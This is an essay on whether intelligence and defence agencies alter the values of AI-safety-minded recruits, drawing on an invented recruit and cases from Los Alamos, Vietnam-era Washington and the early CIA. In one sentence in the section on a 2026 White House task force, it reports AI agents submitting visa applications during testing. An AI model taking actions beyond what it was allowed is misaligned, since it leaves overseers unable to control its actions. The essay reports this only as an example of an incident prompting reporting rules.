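# Do National Security Agencies Change the People Who Join Them to Make AI Safer?

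## The question and the agencies it concerns

National security agencies are a state's defense and intelligence bodies, together with the government units that work under the same secrecy rules. In the United States they include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Defense. Some people apply to these agencies mainly to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as developers losing control of a system they cannot correct or somebody using one to make a pathogen. These safety-motivated recruits hope to restrain the technology from inside. Critics expect them to adopt the agency's view of threats, its habits of secrecy and its attention to adversaries. Others reply that recruits who change their minds after reading classified files may simply be better informed.

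### What would count as drift

Ruth, an invented recruit, is thirty-one and has spent four years testing language models at a nonprofit. She checks whether they can help a user break into a network or grow a dangerous virus, and she publishes nearly everything she finds. An intelligence agency hires her to run similar tests on American and foreign models. Five years later, her old colleagues think she has changed.

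They point to her threat perception, her estimate of which dangers are most likely and most serious. When she joined, she ranked loss of control over an AI system first and a Chinese lead in the technology some way below it. Now she ranks them the other way round, and when a friend asks what changed her mind, her only answer is that everybody at work sees it that way.

Ruth's attitude to secrecy has changed too. She used to think that developers and governments should publish a safety failure unless the details would help an attacker. Now she marks her own results secret without weighing whether she should, and is annoyed when an outside laboratory publishes. Obeying the classification rules would not count as drift, because she agreed to that in advance, but no longer noticing their drawbacks would.

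Her colleagues also complain of adversary focus, the habit of judging a policy first by its effect on a rival state. When someone proposes that companies stop training a certain class of model until testers understand it, Ruth asks what Beijing would do with the extra months, whereas when she was younger she would have asked whether the pause lowers the chance of an accident. Somebody in government has to ask about Beijing, but her colleagues worry that she asks about it first every time and that a bad answer ends the discussion.

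Whether any of this is value drift depends on why it happened. Value drift is a lasting change in a person's aims that she would have rejected beforehand and that better evidence does not explain. (AI researchers also use the phrase for models whose goals shift, but here it refers only to people.) Suppose that in her third year Ruth reads intercepted reports showing that a foreign laboratory is more advanced and more careless than outsiders believe, and she moves the rival up her list. This is not value drift, because her aim is still fewer AI disasters and the same reports would have led her to make the same change on her first day.

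Or suppose she stops raising loss of control in meetings because her section chief has heard it six times and she wants to save his patience for a decision that matters. In this case only her conduct has changed. James Thomson, a former State Department and White House official, called the danger of such silence the effectiveness trap in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). An official says nothing now to keep influence for later, and may never find the moment to use it.

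Threat perception fits the definition of drift awkwardly because an estimate of danger is a belief, not an aim. A change in Ruth's estimate is best treated as drift only when nothing she learned explains it and it has changed what she works for. As a rough test, her friends can ask what she learned and whether it would have persuaded her when she applied for the job. This test is weaker than it sounds, because people are good at finding reasons afterwards, Ruth will remember her earlier views poorly unless she wrote them down, and her friends may not be allowed to read the decisive document.

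### Why an agency's staff may think alike

If a survey found that the staff of Ruth's agency worry far more about China than AI researchers elsewhere do, the agency may have changed them through organizational socialization, the process by which newcomers learn, and may adopt, an organization's beliefs, norms and habits. For example, in Ruth's first months a senior analyst moves the paragraph on accidents in her drafts to an annex and asks in the margin what the finding means for the adversary's timetable. By the tenth draft, Ruth starts with the adversary without being told to.

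The same survey result could come from selection, meaning that members already differed from outsiders before they joined. Ruth applied partly because she already thought that states would decide how AI turns out. A friend at the nonprofit who saw governments as the main danger never applied. Attrition could also produce the result, if some kinds of people quit or lose their jobs more often than others. Two colleagues joined with Ruth for the same reasons, and one resigned in his second year because he could no longer publish. The office then looked more uniform, though nobody in it had changed their mind.

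Comparing insiders with outsiders only once cannot separate these explanations. A researcher has to question the same people before they join and again years later, including those who have left.

### Compliance, identification and internalization

If an agency influences a recruit, the influence may be shallow or deep. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman drew the standard distinction between three kinds of influence in *Compliance, Identification, and Internalization* (1958). In compliance, a person acts as others expect, without believing in it, to gain a reward or avoid a penalty. In identification, she adopts a view because it is part of a relationship she values with a person or group. In internalization, she adopts a view as her own because its content fits her existing values.

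Kelman tested the idea on first-year students at a Black college in 1954, shortly before the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. The students heard a recorded speaker argue that some private Black colleges should stay all-Black even if the court ended segregation. Kelman presented the speaker to different groups as a man who controlled the college's funds, an admired student leader, or an expert on the subject. He then measured agreement on a questionnaire the students believed the speaker would see, on an anonymous one straight afterwards, and on another some weeks later in a different setting. Students agreed with the man who controlled the funds mainly when they thought he would read their answers. Agreement with the student leader continued when students answered anonymously but faded once they were no longer thinking about him. Agreement with the expert lasted best.

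Ruth's working life illustrates each of these. She shows compliance when she marks a memo secret because the reviewer would otherwise return it, though she privately thinks the marking is absurd. She shows identification when she talks about "the race" because the team she admires does, then drops the phrase within months of moving to a university. She would show internalization if, years later, alone and writing something nobody had assigned, she still began with what a rival state would do.

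Internalization is the most likely of these processes to last, so it comes closest to drift. It still differs from drift because, on Kelman's account, people internalize views that agree with their existing values, and they would often have accepted such views beforehand. Identification can do damage even if it doesn't last. If Ruth thinks like her team only while she is on it, she still thinks like her team whenever she advises on a decision. Kelman's students heard one recording and answered questions over a few weeks, so his experiment supports the distinction between these processes but doesn't show how often each occurs in a career.

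### What joining involves

Ruth cannot start work until investigators have looked into her background. American applicants for classified work fill in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, debts, drug use, foreign travel and foreign friends. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant, and the CIA and the NSA add a polygraph test. Officials then weigh the file against a government-wide list of thirteen concerns, including foreign influence and outside activities. An AI researcher may have trouble here simply because many of her co-authors are likely to be citizens of other countries. The process often takes months and can take more than a year.

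If Ruth passes vetting, she receives a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information and can be withdrawn. She also needs a work reason to see each file. Checks continue while she holds the clearance, and she has to report foreign trips and close foreign contacts. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance. Ruth's job requires one, so an official who withdraws it in effect ends her employment there, and perhaps her prospects at any similar agency.

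She also signs a lifelong secrecy agreement, which requires her to submit any later writing about intelligence matters for review before she shows it to a publisher. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book on the fall of Saigon without that review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets, yet in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court awarded the government everything he had earned from it. Reviewers may remove classified material and have no authority to cut criticism as such, but Ruth would still have to submit an article about her old agency's handling of AI to them first. British law is stricter in one respect. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, current and former members of the intelligence services commit a crime if they disclose information about that work without authority, and prosecutors need not show that the disclosure did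 harm. Rules like these also limit whom Ruth can consult about her conclusions, which can affect the quality of her judgment.

### Why people who worry about AI want these jobs

The most obvious reason to join an agency to make AI safer is that governments decide things researchers can only recommend, such as which chips a company may export or what it must report after an accident. Agencies also have evidence that no university has, especially about foreign AI programs. And government has so few technical people that one person who understands how a model fails can hope to make a difference.

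Access to the models has also become an attraction. In an executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump praised American developers and added that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. The order lets officials preview powerful new models for up to 30 days, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. It also provides for classified benchmarking, meaning secret standard tests of what models can do, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, though this entry in a database of AI law is a machine summary that has not been reviewed. There would then be a counterpart to Ruth's old public work that only cleared staff can see.

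Some safety-motivated people are preparing for the possibility that a government will build advanced AI itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some such project by 2027 or 2028. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. In November 2025 Trump launched the more modest Genesis Mission. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a platform that joins the supercomputers and data of the national laboratories to speed up science, which falls short of a state program to build the most capable AI in the world. These people still hope to be in place early, because anyone who waits for the announcement will still be applying for a security clearance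 when others settle the design. The risk is that competent safety staff make such a project easier to start.

### The Super Intelligence Force

A recruit who joined an American agency in late 2026 would find that agency close to the center of AI policy. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, citing the Washington Post, noted that intelligence agencies had sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models. On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The safety literature uses the term for a machine far more capable than any human, but it is now Washington's official name for AI in general. The same order directed the formation of a Super Intelligence Force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

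Trump announced the Force on 4 October. According to MeriTalk, he said its task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of all Americans. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. He heads the country's intelligence agencies and advises the president on their findings. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology; Andrew Ferguson, who runs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the office that manages the federal civil service. The chair and vice chairs report to Trump and his chief of staff.

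These officials speak explicitly about staying ahead of adversaries. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. MeriTalk reported that Kupor told CNBC the goal was to "continue to win" and to do so responsibly, and that slowing down would not stop other adversaries from advancing. Neither man can have absorbed this view from long service in intelligence. Clayton took office as director on 3 August 2026 after a career as a corporate lawyer, financial regulator and prosecutor, and Kupor runs a personnel office. Staying ahead is the policy of an elected administration. If Ruth comes to share that priority, she may have taken it from her agency's culture or from the government of the day, and a study of recruits from this period would have to distinguish between the two.

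The Force also has work that a safety-motivated recruit would see as AI safety work. It held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) described this as the start of a 120-day window. At the meeting, the Force agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and what the White House called "model control and accountability". Michael is to design a channel through which companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), so a defense official will oversee much of what the government hears about AI failures. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification. Two days after the meeting, Clayton called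 the government "the cop on the beat" and pointed to a case in which Anthropic's AI agents had submitted visa applications during testing. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reported that he gave this case as a reason to consider requiring companies to report such incidents.

It is unclear how much of this the Force can enforce. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew what authority the role carried, or whether it would include safety standards or the review of advanced models. The Force's report to Trump must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation,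 according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The 120 days end on 12 February 2027 if counted from the adoption of the charter.

Meanwhile, the Justice Department has set up a companion task force against foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters that misuse AI. On 3 December, members of the Force met the six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they agreed on. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and to announce how it will check that the models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those internal controls are to follow by 31 January 2027, twelve days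 before the Force's report is due.

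## The view that the agency changes the recruit

People who warn Ruth against the job think ordinary working life at the agency will change her mind, even if no one there tries to. She will take the training course, pick up the vocabulary, make friends, get absorbed in a project and start to care what her section chief thinks of her. Each of these will make it a little harder to act on the worry that brought her there. If these critics are right, her sincerity will do little to protect her. Their evidence comes from companies that hire graduates, the nuclear weapons field, the White House during the Vietnam War and the early CIA.

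### How organizations train newcomers

Researchers usually describe how organizations treat new members in terms that two management scholars at MIT devised. *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977), a working paper published in final form in 1979, sets out six dimensions, each running between two opposite practices. The table applies them to an intelligence agency and to Ruth.

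| Dimension | What it means for a newcomer | Likely practice at a secret agency |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | She trains in a class, or alone | Classes for career officers; a specialist like Ruth may come in alone |
| Formal or informal | She trains apart from regular staff, or learns on the job | Formal courses, then a long apprenticeship |
| Sequential or random | She passes through set stages, or follows no clear order | Sequential: vetting, clearance, then access to particular files |
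| Fixed or variable | She knows how long each stage will last, or does not | Variable: nobody can tell her when vetting will end |
| Serial or disjunctive | Someone who has done the job trains her, or she has no predecessor | Serial for most analysts; disjunctive for an office's first AI tester |
| Investiture or divestiture | Her employer confirms the identity she brings, or strips part of it away | Both: the agency hires her for her expertise and then stops her publishing |

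Van Maanen and Schein expected some combinations of induction methods to produce custodians, who take over a role and hand it on unchanged. A newcomer who has to clear one stage before the next, without knowing how long each will last, has good reason not to annoy whoever decides when she moves on. An experienced predecessor shows her how people have always done the job. If she has also lost part of her old identity, she is less able to resist the new one. Van Maanen and Schein expected the boldest changes, including changes to what a role is for, from people who come in alone, learn informally, follow no set order, have no predecessor and work for an employer who likes them as they are.

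Ruth's case is mixed. Her vetting was sequential and variable, and the secrecy rules took away the publications that had made her reputation. But if she is the first person in her office to test AI models, she has no predecessor to teach her the office's way of doing it. The next tester won't have that advantage, because they will learn the job from Ruth.

Some evidence supports the general pattern. Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, questioned business school graduates four months and ten months into new jobs. Graduates whose employers used more structured onboarding made fewer attempts to change their roles and identified more with the organization. They also reported less stress, more satisfaction and less desire to quit. Being absorbed therefore seems fairly pleasant, and a recruit who watches for signs of pressure may not notice it happening.

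The study relied on graduates' descriptions of themselves, however. QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization*, a guide for child welfare agencies, warns that research has not shown that such practices cause the outcomes associated with them. Employers with structured training may attract people who like structure. Leaving a job description unchanged is also not the same as giving up a moral purpose. The study supports only the claim that structured entry and conformity go together in ordinary firms.

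### Learning the experts' language

A newcomer also learns how her colleagues talk. In the summer of 1984, Carol Cohn was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy. Her lecturers were civilian experts who moved between government, universities and think tanks. She was appalled by how calmly they discussed nuclear war and curious how anyone could think that way, so she stayed for a year at the host university's center on defense technology and arms control. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) divided what happened to her into four stages.

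At first Cohn only listened. The experts called the destruction of cities "countervalue attacks" and dead civilians "collateral damage." A "clean bomb" was one that released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. She found the experts funny, intelligent and decent, and liked many of them, though she had expected cold-blooded men.

Next Cohn learned to speak as they did, which mostly meant learning acronyms, and she was surprised by how much she enjoyed it. The words were quick and racy, and using them made her feel like an insider. Fluency also made her feel in control. The more of these conversations she joined, the less nuclear war frightened her, though the danger had not changed. She thought one reason was that the vocabulary suited people who plan to use the weapons and had almost no terms for what a victim would see.

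In the third stage she tried to question the experts' assumptions, and vowed to do it in plain English. They treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to their jargon they gave her long, serious answers, but she could not express her concerns in it. Anyone who used the word "peace" sounded like an activist, and the nearest respectable term, "strategic stability", referred to a balance of weapons. Then she found it hard even to keep those concerns in mind, and could talk about nuclear weapons for days without once thinking of the people they would burn.

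Cohn gives an example from a magazine article on arms control. Its author imagined two countries whose missiles carried one warhead each, and assumed that an attacker needed two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo. If each side has 1,000 missiles and one side fires 200, it destroys 100 and has 800 left against the victim's 900, so by this reasoning the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed". If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker needs only 20 missiles to destroy 100, and then leads by 980 to 900. The arithmetic is correct, and it helps anyone who wants to remove the temptation to strike first. But in both cases 200 nuclear explosions have devastated one country and left the other untouched. Cohn could make sense of the conclusion only when she noticed that the article's author had counted missiles and left out people.

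She called the last stage "the terror". By then she was thinking in the experts' terms. She got excited about a new military argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, and a day or two later was horrified that she had forgotten the moral argument. Another time she worked hard to discover that two rival arms control proposals both assumed a permanent conflict with the Soviet Union, then realized that she had known this before she came to the center.

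This comes close to value drift. Cohn had stopped using her earlier views, although neither argument nor secret evidence had shown them to be wrong. She concluded that learning such a language changes how a newcomer thinks and doesn't just add to her vocabulary. Critics of nuclear policy therefore have to choose between being ignored by the experts for speaking plainly and gradually losing hold of their criticism by speaking as the experts do. Cohn also suspected that officials often used strategic reasoning to justify decisions they had made on other grounds. If so, a critic who becomes fluent gains less influence than she expected.

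Something similar could happen in Ruth's office if her colleagues measure every policy in months of American lead over China. They then record a six-month pause in training as minus six in the briefing. An accident that the pause might prevent has no number, so they put it in the annex or leave it out. Ruth can argue skillfully that the pause would shorten the lead by only four months, and may not notice that she has accepted months of lead as the way to measure policy.

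Cohn's evidence is one person's report on her own mind, and she went in expecting to find something wrong. She worked at a university center, where she had no clearance or career at stake, so the pressure on Ruth would probably be greater. But Cohn recovered well enough to write a fierce critique. She considered the year worthwhile and said it had given her questions she could not have asked as an outsider.

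### Community and nuclear tests

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, did fieldwork in the late 1980s among career weapons scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons for the American government. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he reported that their politics were mixed. Some were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War, which suggests that weapons laboratories don't attract only hawks.

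Gusterson's explanation was that these scientists had joined a community as well as taken a job. Many lived in the same town, and they shared the belief that the purpose of nuclear weapons was to prevent a war. A young physicist with doubts met clever, friendly people who had already resolved the same doubts. Nobody required him to change his politics, and he could see from his colleagues that a person could vote for liberals, go to church and design warheads.

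A newcomer became a full member by going through a nuclear test. A designer first had to win his idea a place in the testing program, competing with rival proposals and answering questions from skeptical senior scientists. A large team then prepared the device, took it to the Nevada desert, and waited through the countdown to see whether it would explode underground as calculated. Gusterson compared this to a rite of passage, such as an initiation that makes a child an adult. Scientists who had been through it had a new standing among their colleagues.

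The tests also changed how scientists felt about the weapons. A designer felt anxious before a test and, if the device worked, felt a sense of mastery afterward. Gusterson argued that, over many tests, scientists came to feel that people could control nuclear weapons and that deterrence was therefore dependable. An explosion in Nevada may show that a design works, but deterrence also depends on two governments staying calm in a crisis, which a test can't show.

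AI testing could produce the same misplaced confidence. Suppose Ruth's team attacks a model's safeguards forty times and they hold every time. She has good reason to trust the safeguards against those attacks. But she may also start to trust the program her tests serve, though none of the tests concerned whether anyone should build the next model.

Gusterson's scientists are weaker evidence of changed values than they seem. He met them after they had taken the job, so he could not observe their earlier beliefs, and all of them had been willing to join a weapons laboratory. Many kept their liberal politics and came to see weapons work as compatible with them. His fieldwork shows how a group can make such work feel normal without asking anyone to give up their beliefs.

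### Momentum at Los Alamos

Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb joined because they feared that Germany would build one first, but that reason no longer held by the time they finished. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team, thought the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Hitler from using his. In recollections printed in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said that he was unhappy about the work from the beginning but stayed because the Germans might find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on a bomb long before. According to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to the *Rotblat Account*, he left before Christmas.

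*Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Rotblat in *Science*, called him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. The *CERN Courier* noted that few people in the laboratory questioned whether to go on, although it was common knowledge there that Japan lacked the resources to build one.

Robert Wilson, who led the laboratory's research division, tried to explain this decades later in the documentary *The Day After Trinity*. He said he would like to think that he had stopped to take stock when Germany surrendered in May 1945, and then walked away. Given everything he believed before, during and after the war, he could not understand why he hadn't, but leaving "simply was not in the air". The scientists were working day and night toward the first test, and Wilson often worked until he nearly dropped, slept a little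 and went back. Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist and the brother of the laboratory's director, remembered that hatred of fascism had driven much of the early effort, yet nobody slowed down when Germany surrendered. He said they kept going because they were anxious to see the bomb work, not because they understood what it would mean for the war with Japan.

Wilson did try once to get people to stop and think, by calling a meeting on "The Impact of the Gadget on Civilization", "the gadget" being the laboratory's name for the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, tried to talk him out of it but then attended, as did perhaps thirty to fifty others. They discussed whether they should continue and whether the work had become morally wrong. Oppenheimer argued that the world ought to know about the bomb while governments were still forming the United Nations, because otherwise they would design it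 without knowing what it had to control. Everyone agreed and went back to work harder than before.

Oppenheimer's argument was respectable, and it appealed to exactly the people who were worried. Delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, and the first test took place on 16 July. If the purpose was to inform the people who drafted the charter, the scientists missed their deadline by nearly three weeks but kept working after it passed. In the Nuclear Museum's later *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, Wilson spoke of Oppenheimer's unwillingness to discuss the morality of the bomb with him.

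Rotblat's colleagues also had no chance to learn from his example. Security officials had a thick file accusing him of spying, and they forbade him to tell other scientists why he was leaving, according to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament movement he later helped to lead. In the film, Wilson said he knew of nobody who had left, though he allowed that someone might have. Rotblat had left about five months before Germany surrendered. Nobody can know whether Wilson would have followed him, but people find it easier to consider a step that a colleague has already taken.

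Wilson insisted that his values had not changed, which is why his own conduct puzzled him. The case suggests that an absorbing project can keep people from acting on values they still hold. Safety-motivated recruits who join an AI project because a rival might succeed first are in a similar position. If the rival fails, they may overlook it as easily as the Los Alamos scientists did. The recruits would be under less pressure in one respect, since the Los Alamos scientists were working during a world war that they hoped to end.

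### Tact, ambition and tame dissent

In Washington twenty years later, several officials did object to US policy in Vietnam, but their objections made little difference. Thomson, who described the effectiveness trap, had worked on East Asia policy from 1961 to 1966. He served under three senior State Department officials in turn and then spent two years on the National Security Council staff, according to the Overseas Press Club of America, which gave his article an award. He had doubts about the war himself and wanted to explain why the doubters had achieved so little.

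Part of Thomson's answer was what he called the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues warmly encouraged him to become their devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. The escalation continued, but Thomson supposed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right and that the others felt they had given the opposing case a fair hearing. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's superior called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson confessed that the label gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance.

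Ruth's section chief might introduce her to visitors as the office worrier. Everyone would smile, and she would be pleased that he thought of her that way. But by then her colleagues would know what she was going to say, and they could discount it in advance.

Ambition also keeps officials quiet. Thomson described "effectiveness" as a mysterious mixture of training, style and connections, and thought the most damaging rumor about an official was that he was losing it. So an official saves his objections for the issues that matter most. Suppose he thinks each objection uses up a tenth of his influence and next month's decision will probably matter more than today's. It is sensible for him to keep quiet today, but if he reasons the same way every month, he never objects. Resigning is no easier, because an American official who quits has no seat in a legislature to return to, and by staying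 he can always hope to prevent a few bad things.

Doubters were also useful to the policy, because their superiors reasoned that they would be best at soothing critics outside government. One of Thomson's senior colleagues shared his doubts and had followed Indochina since the mid-1950s, yet he spent about three quarters of his time on public relations for the war. Thomson himself prepared a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. As a gesture to his conscience, he fought to add a question mark to the title, but lost. An agency with a controversial AI program would have the same reason to send its safety-motivated staff to reassure AI researchers, who would be more likely to believe them than to believe a general.

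Thomson thought exhaustion mattered more than people usually assumed. Officials who had worked on Vietnam for four to seven years could no longer think freshly or see what else was possible. They had also taken part in a chain of decisions, so changing their minds meant admitting that the whole chain was wrong. He ended with a story about Henry Stimson, a former secretary of war. When somebody asked how to bring peace to the world, Stimson supposedly advised bringing a few able people who believed it was possible to Washington, working them until they stopped believing it, and then replacing them with new believers.

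Thomson was explaining his own conduct, and he wrote when the war was already going badly. He conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Still, Ball's case is hard for optimists to answer, because he kept his aims and spoke his mind, and the president escalated the war anyway. So Ruth's friends need to show that she still believes what she believed at thirty-one, and they also need some reason to think that her objections ever change a decision.

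### Cord Meyer's conversion

Cord Meyer appears to have changed his beliefs as well as his conduct. At 27 he was president of the United World Federalists, who hoped to prevent atomic war through a limited federation of nations. Time's *In a Drawing Room* portrayed him as a young man on a crusade, talking night and day to anyone who would listen. He had lost an eye to a Japanese grenade on Guam, and his twin brother had died on Okinawa. In his short story "Waves of Darkness", a marine imagines urging both armies to throw down their guns. In 1951 Meyer joined the CIA, where he stayed for 26 years and rose to second in command of its clandestine operations.

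Merle Miller, a novelist who had admired Meyer in the 1940s, tried to make sense of this in a magazine profile, *One man's long journey* (1973). It describes Meyer's visit the year before to the publisher Harper & Row. Meyer asked people there, including an old ally from the world government movement, to let the CIA read the proofs of a forthcoming book that claimed the agency was involved in the drug trade in Southeast Asia. The publisher agreed, but printed the book without the changes the CIA requested. Miller thought that the Meyer he had known more than twenty years earlier would have dismissed such a scene as preposterous.

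However, much of the change came before Meyer had anything to do with the CIA. After the war he helped lead the American Veterans Committee, a liberal alternative to the older veterans' groups. The Communist Party told its members to join, and one of the committee's leaders, Franklin D. Roosevelt Jr., admitted to Time that the Communists had left it "tattered and torn". Meyer fought them in all-night meetings, and they called him "the fig leaf of American imperialism". In 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb. Meyer (1980) wrote in his memoir, *Facing Reality*, that he became convinced during that year that events had overtaken the attempt to transform the United Nations. He resigned as president of the federalists that fall. *Cord Meyer Jr., Communism Fighter at C.I.A., Dies at 80* (2001), a newspaper obituary, added that the Berlin blockade and the invasion of South Korea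 had troubled him. It also quoted Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, who said he had been a consistent anti-communist even when he supported world government.

By the time Meyer started work at the CIA in October 1951, he had already given up on reforming the United Nations and saw Soviet communism as a serious threat, so the agency cannot have caused either change. He was receptive to his new colleagues' views, though, and they may well have deepened his hostility to the Soviet Union.

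The agency more plausibly changed the methods Meyer would accept. In the veterans' committee he had fought Communists in open debate. At the CIA he took over the division that secretly paid for the international work of the National Student Association, whose ordinary members did not know where the money came from. He thought it unfair when the magazine *Ramparts* exposed this in 1967, and years later he still defended the program, arguing that it let the American point of view be heard. The visit to Harper & Row followed in 1972. If Miller is right about how the younger Meyer would have reacted, Meyer meets half the definition of value drift. It is harder to say whether he had learned something in those years that justified the methods, since much of what he knew was secret.

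He also had personal reasons for loyalty. In 1953, when he had been in the job for two years, the FBI accused him of communist sympathies. Allen Dulles, who had recruited him, assured him that the accusation would not damage his career. A CIA board cleared him, and within a year Dulles promoted him. Meyer doesn't claim that gratitude affected his judgment, but few people would find it easy to turn against an institution that had stood by them.

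Some details of Meyer's recruitment would be familiar to Ruth. Miller recalled that in the early 1950s liberals considered it respectable, even admirable, to join the CIA, because somebody had to keep it out of the hands of reactionaries. When Dulles offered Meyer the job, he said he could not describe it in any detail for security reasons, so Meyer had to agree to the work before he could judge it. A recruit motivated by AI safety may face the same difficulty and find out what the job is only after she has left her old one.

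### The people nobody writes about

All of these accounts are open to the objection that people who change are more likely to be written about than people who don't. A magazine is more likely to profile a crusader for world government who ends up running covert operations than an official who keeps her purpose for twenty years and quietly prevents two bad decisions, especially if both decisions are still secret. If a hundred people join an agency to restrain it and three undergo dramatic conversions, biographers will write about the three, and readers will conclude that agencies convert people. Cohn and Thomson wrote partly because they had noticed something happening to themselves, and people who noticed nothing had no such reason to write. Wilson and Frank Oppenheimer were also looking back over decades, and knowing that the bomb had since killed people in two cities may have affected how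 they remembered their work on it.

The objection is fair to Meyer's case, since one case can't show how often such changes happen. It is weaker against Los Alamos, because the accounts describe a whole group and nobody chose the case by looking for converts. According to *The Day After Trinity*, Oppenheimer was in charge of a walled city of 6,000 people by 1944. Many of its scientists had started work because of the threat of a German bomb. They learned that there would not be one, yet only one scientist is known to have left on moral grounds. Those who stayed were the steady people whom biographers supposedly miss, and they did nothing to slow the work.

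Thomson's account supports this reply, because Ball and Moyers never changed their beliefs. If an agency can neutralize people without changing their beliefs, counting those who kept them will overstate recruits' success. The critics would want to know how many of the officials who kept their beliefs ever stopped anything.

This reply is more convincing about momentum and tame dissent than about lasting changes of belief. The scientists at Los Alamos joined to build a weapon and built it, whereas Ruth joined to restrain one. One departure also doesn't show how many others were uneasy, since some may have stayed because they thought the bomb would shorten the war. Studies that follow recruits over time give better evidence of how often agencies change what people believe, and some researchers have done such studies with soldiers and police officers.

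## The view that agencies select people rather than change them

People who hold the selection view think the staff of Ruth's agency differ from her old friends mainly because of who applied, whom the agency accepted and who stayed. Cord Meyer fits this account fairly well, since he had turned against Soviet communism before the CIA hired him. If the selection view holds in general, Ruth has less to fear from the job than the critics say. Her friends should then ask what kind of safety researcher applies to an intelligence agency.

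### Schneider's model

The standard version of this view comes from Benjamin Schneider, an American organizational psychologist. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), he argued that an organization's culture depends more on who works there than on its structure or technology. A founder starts an organization to pursue certain goals and hires people who share them. Later, others apply because the place seems to suit them, which Schneider called attraction. Managers choose applicants who resemble current members, and new members who don't fit tend to leave. Eventually the members are much alike, even if nobody has changed their mind.

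Schneider used the word "selection" only for the employer's choice. In the wider sense it includes attraction as well.

An intelligence agency has more ways to select people than most employers, because vetting excludes some applicants and puts off others. A safety researcher who has spent summers at a laboratory in Shanghai may give up halfway through vetting, while a colleague who has never worked abroad gets the job. The investigators are looking for security risks and have no interest in either person's opinion of China, but those opinions may well differ, and the agency hires only one of the two researchers.

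Schneider warned that an organization full of similar people may fail to adapt when circumstances change. An agency could therefore have nobody on staff who thinks first of accidents, even if it never changes how its recruits think. The selection view is a reason to worry less about Ruth, but it doesn't rule out this problem at her agency.

Tests of the model have given mixed results. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher had participants choose between job offers from two organizations to see whether each attracted a different kind of person. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but in no other need on the questionnaire, which only weakly supports Schneider's model. But two ordinary employers may look much the same to an applicant, whereas Ruth chose between a nonprofit that publishes nearly everything and an agency that publishes almost nothing.

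### Dividing up a gap

An invented example shows how the three causes can combine. Suppose researchers use a ten-point scale to measure how seriously people take foreign threats, and the public averages 4.0. An agency takes on 100 people, who average 6.0 on their first day. Five years later, 20 of them have left. Those 20 had averaged 5.0 at entry, so the 80 who stayed had averaged 6.25. The 80 now average 7.0, which is 3.0 points above the public.

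| Part of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 6.0 − 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Attrition | 6.25 − 6.0 | 0.25 |
| Change within people | 7.0 − 6.25 | 0.75 |
| Whole gap | 7.0 − 4.0 | 3.0 |

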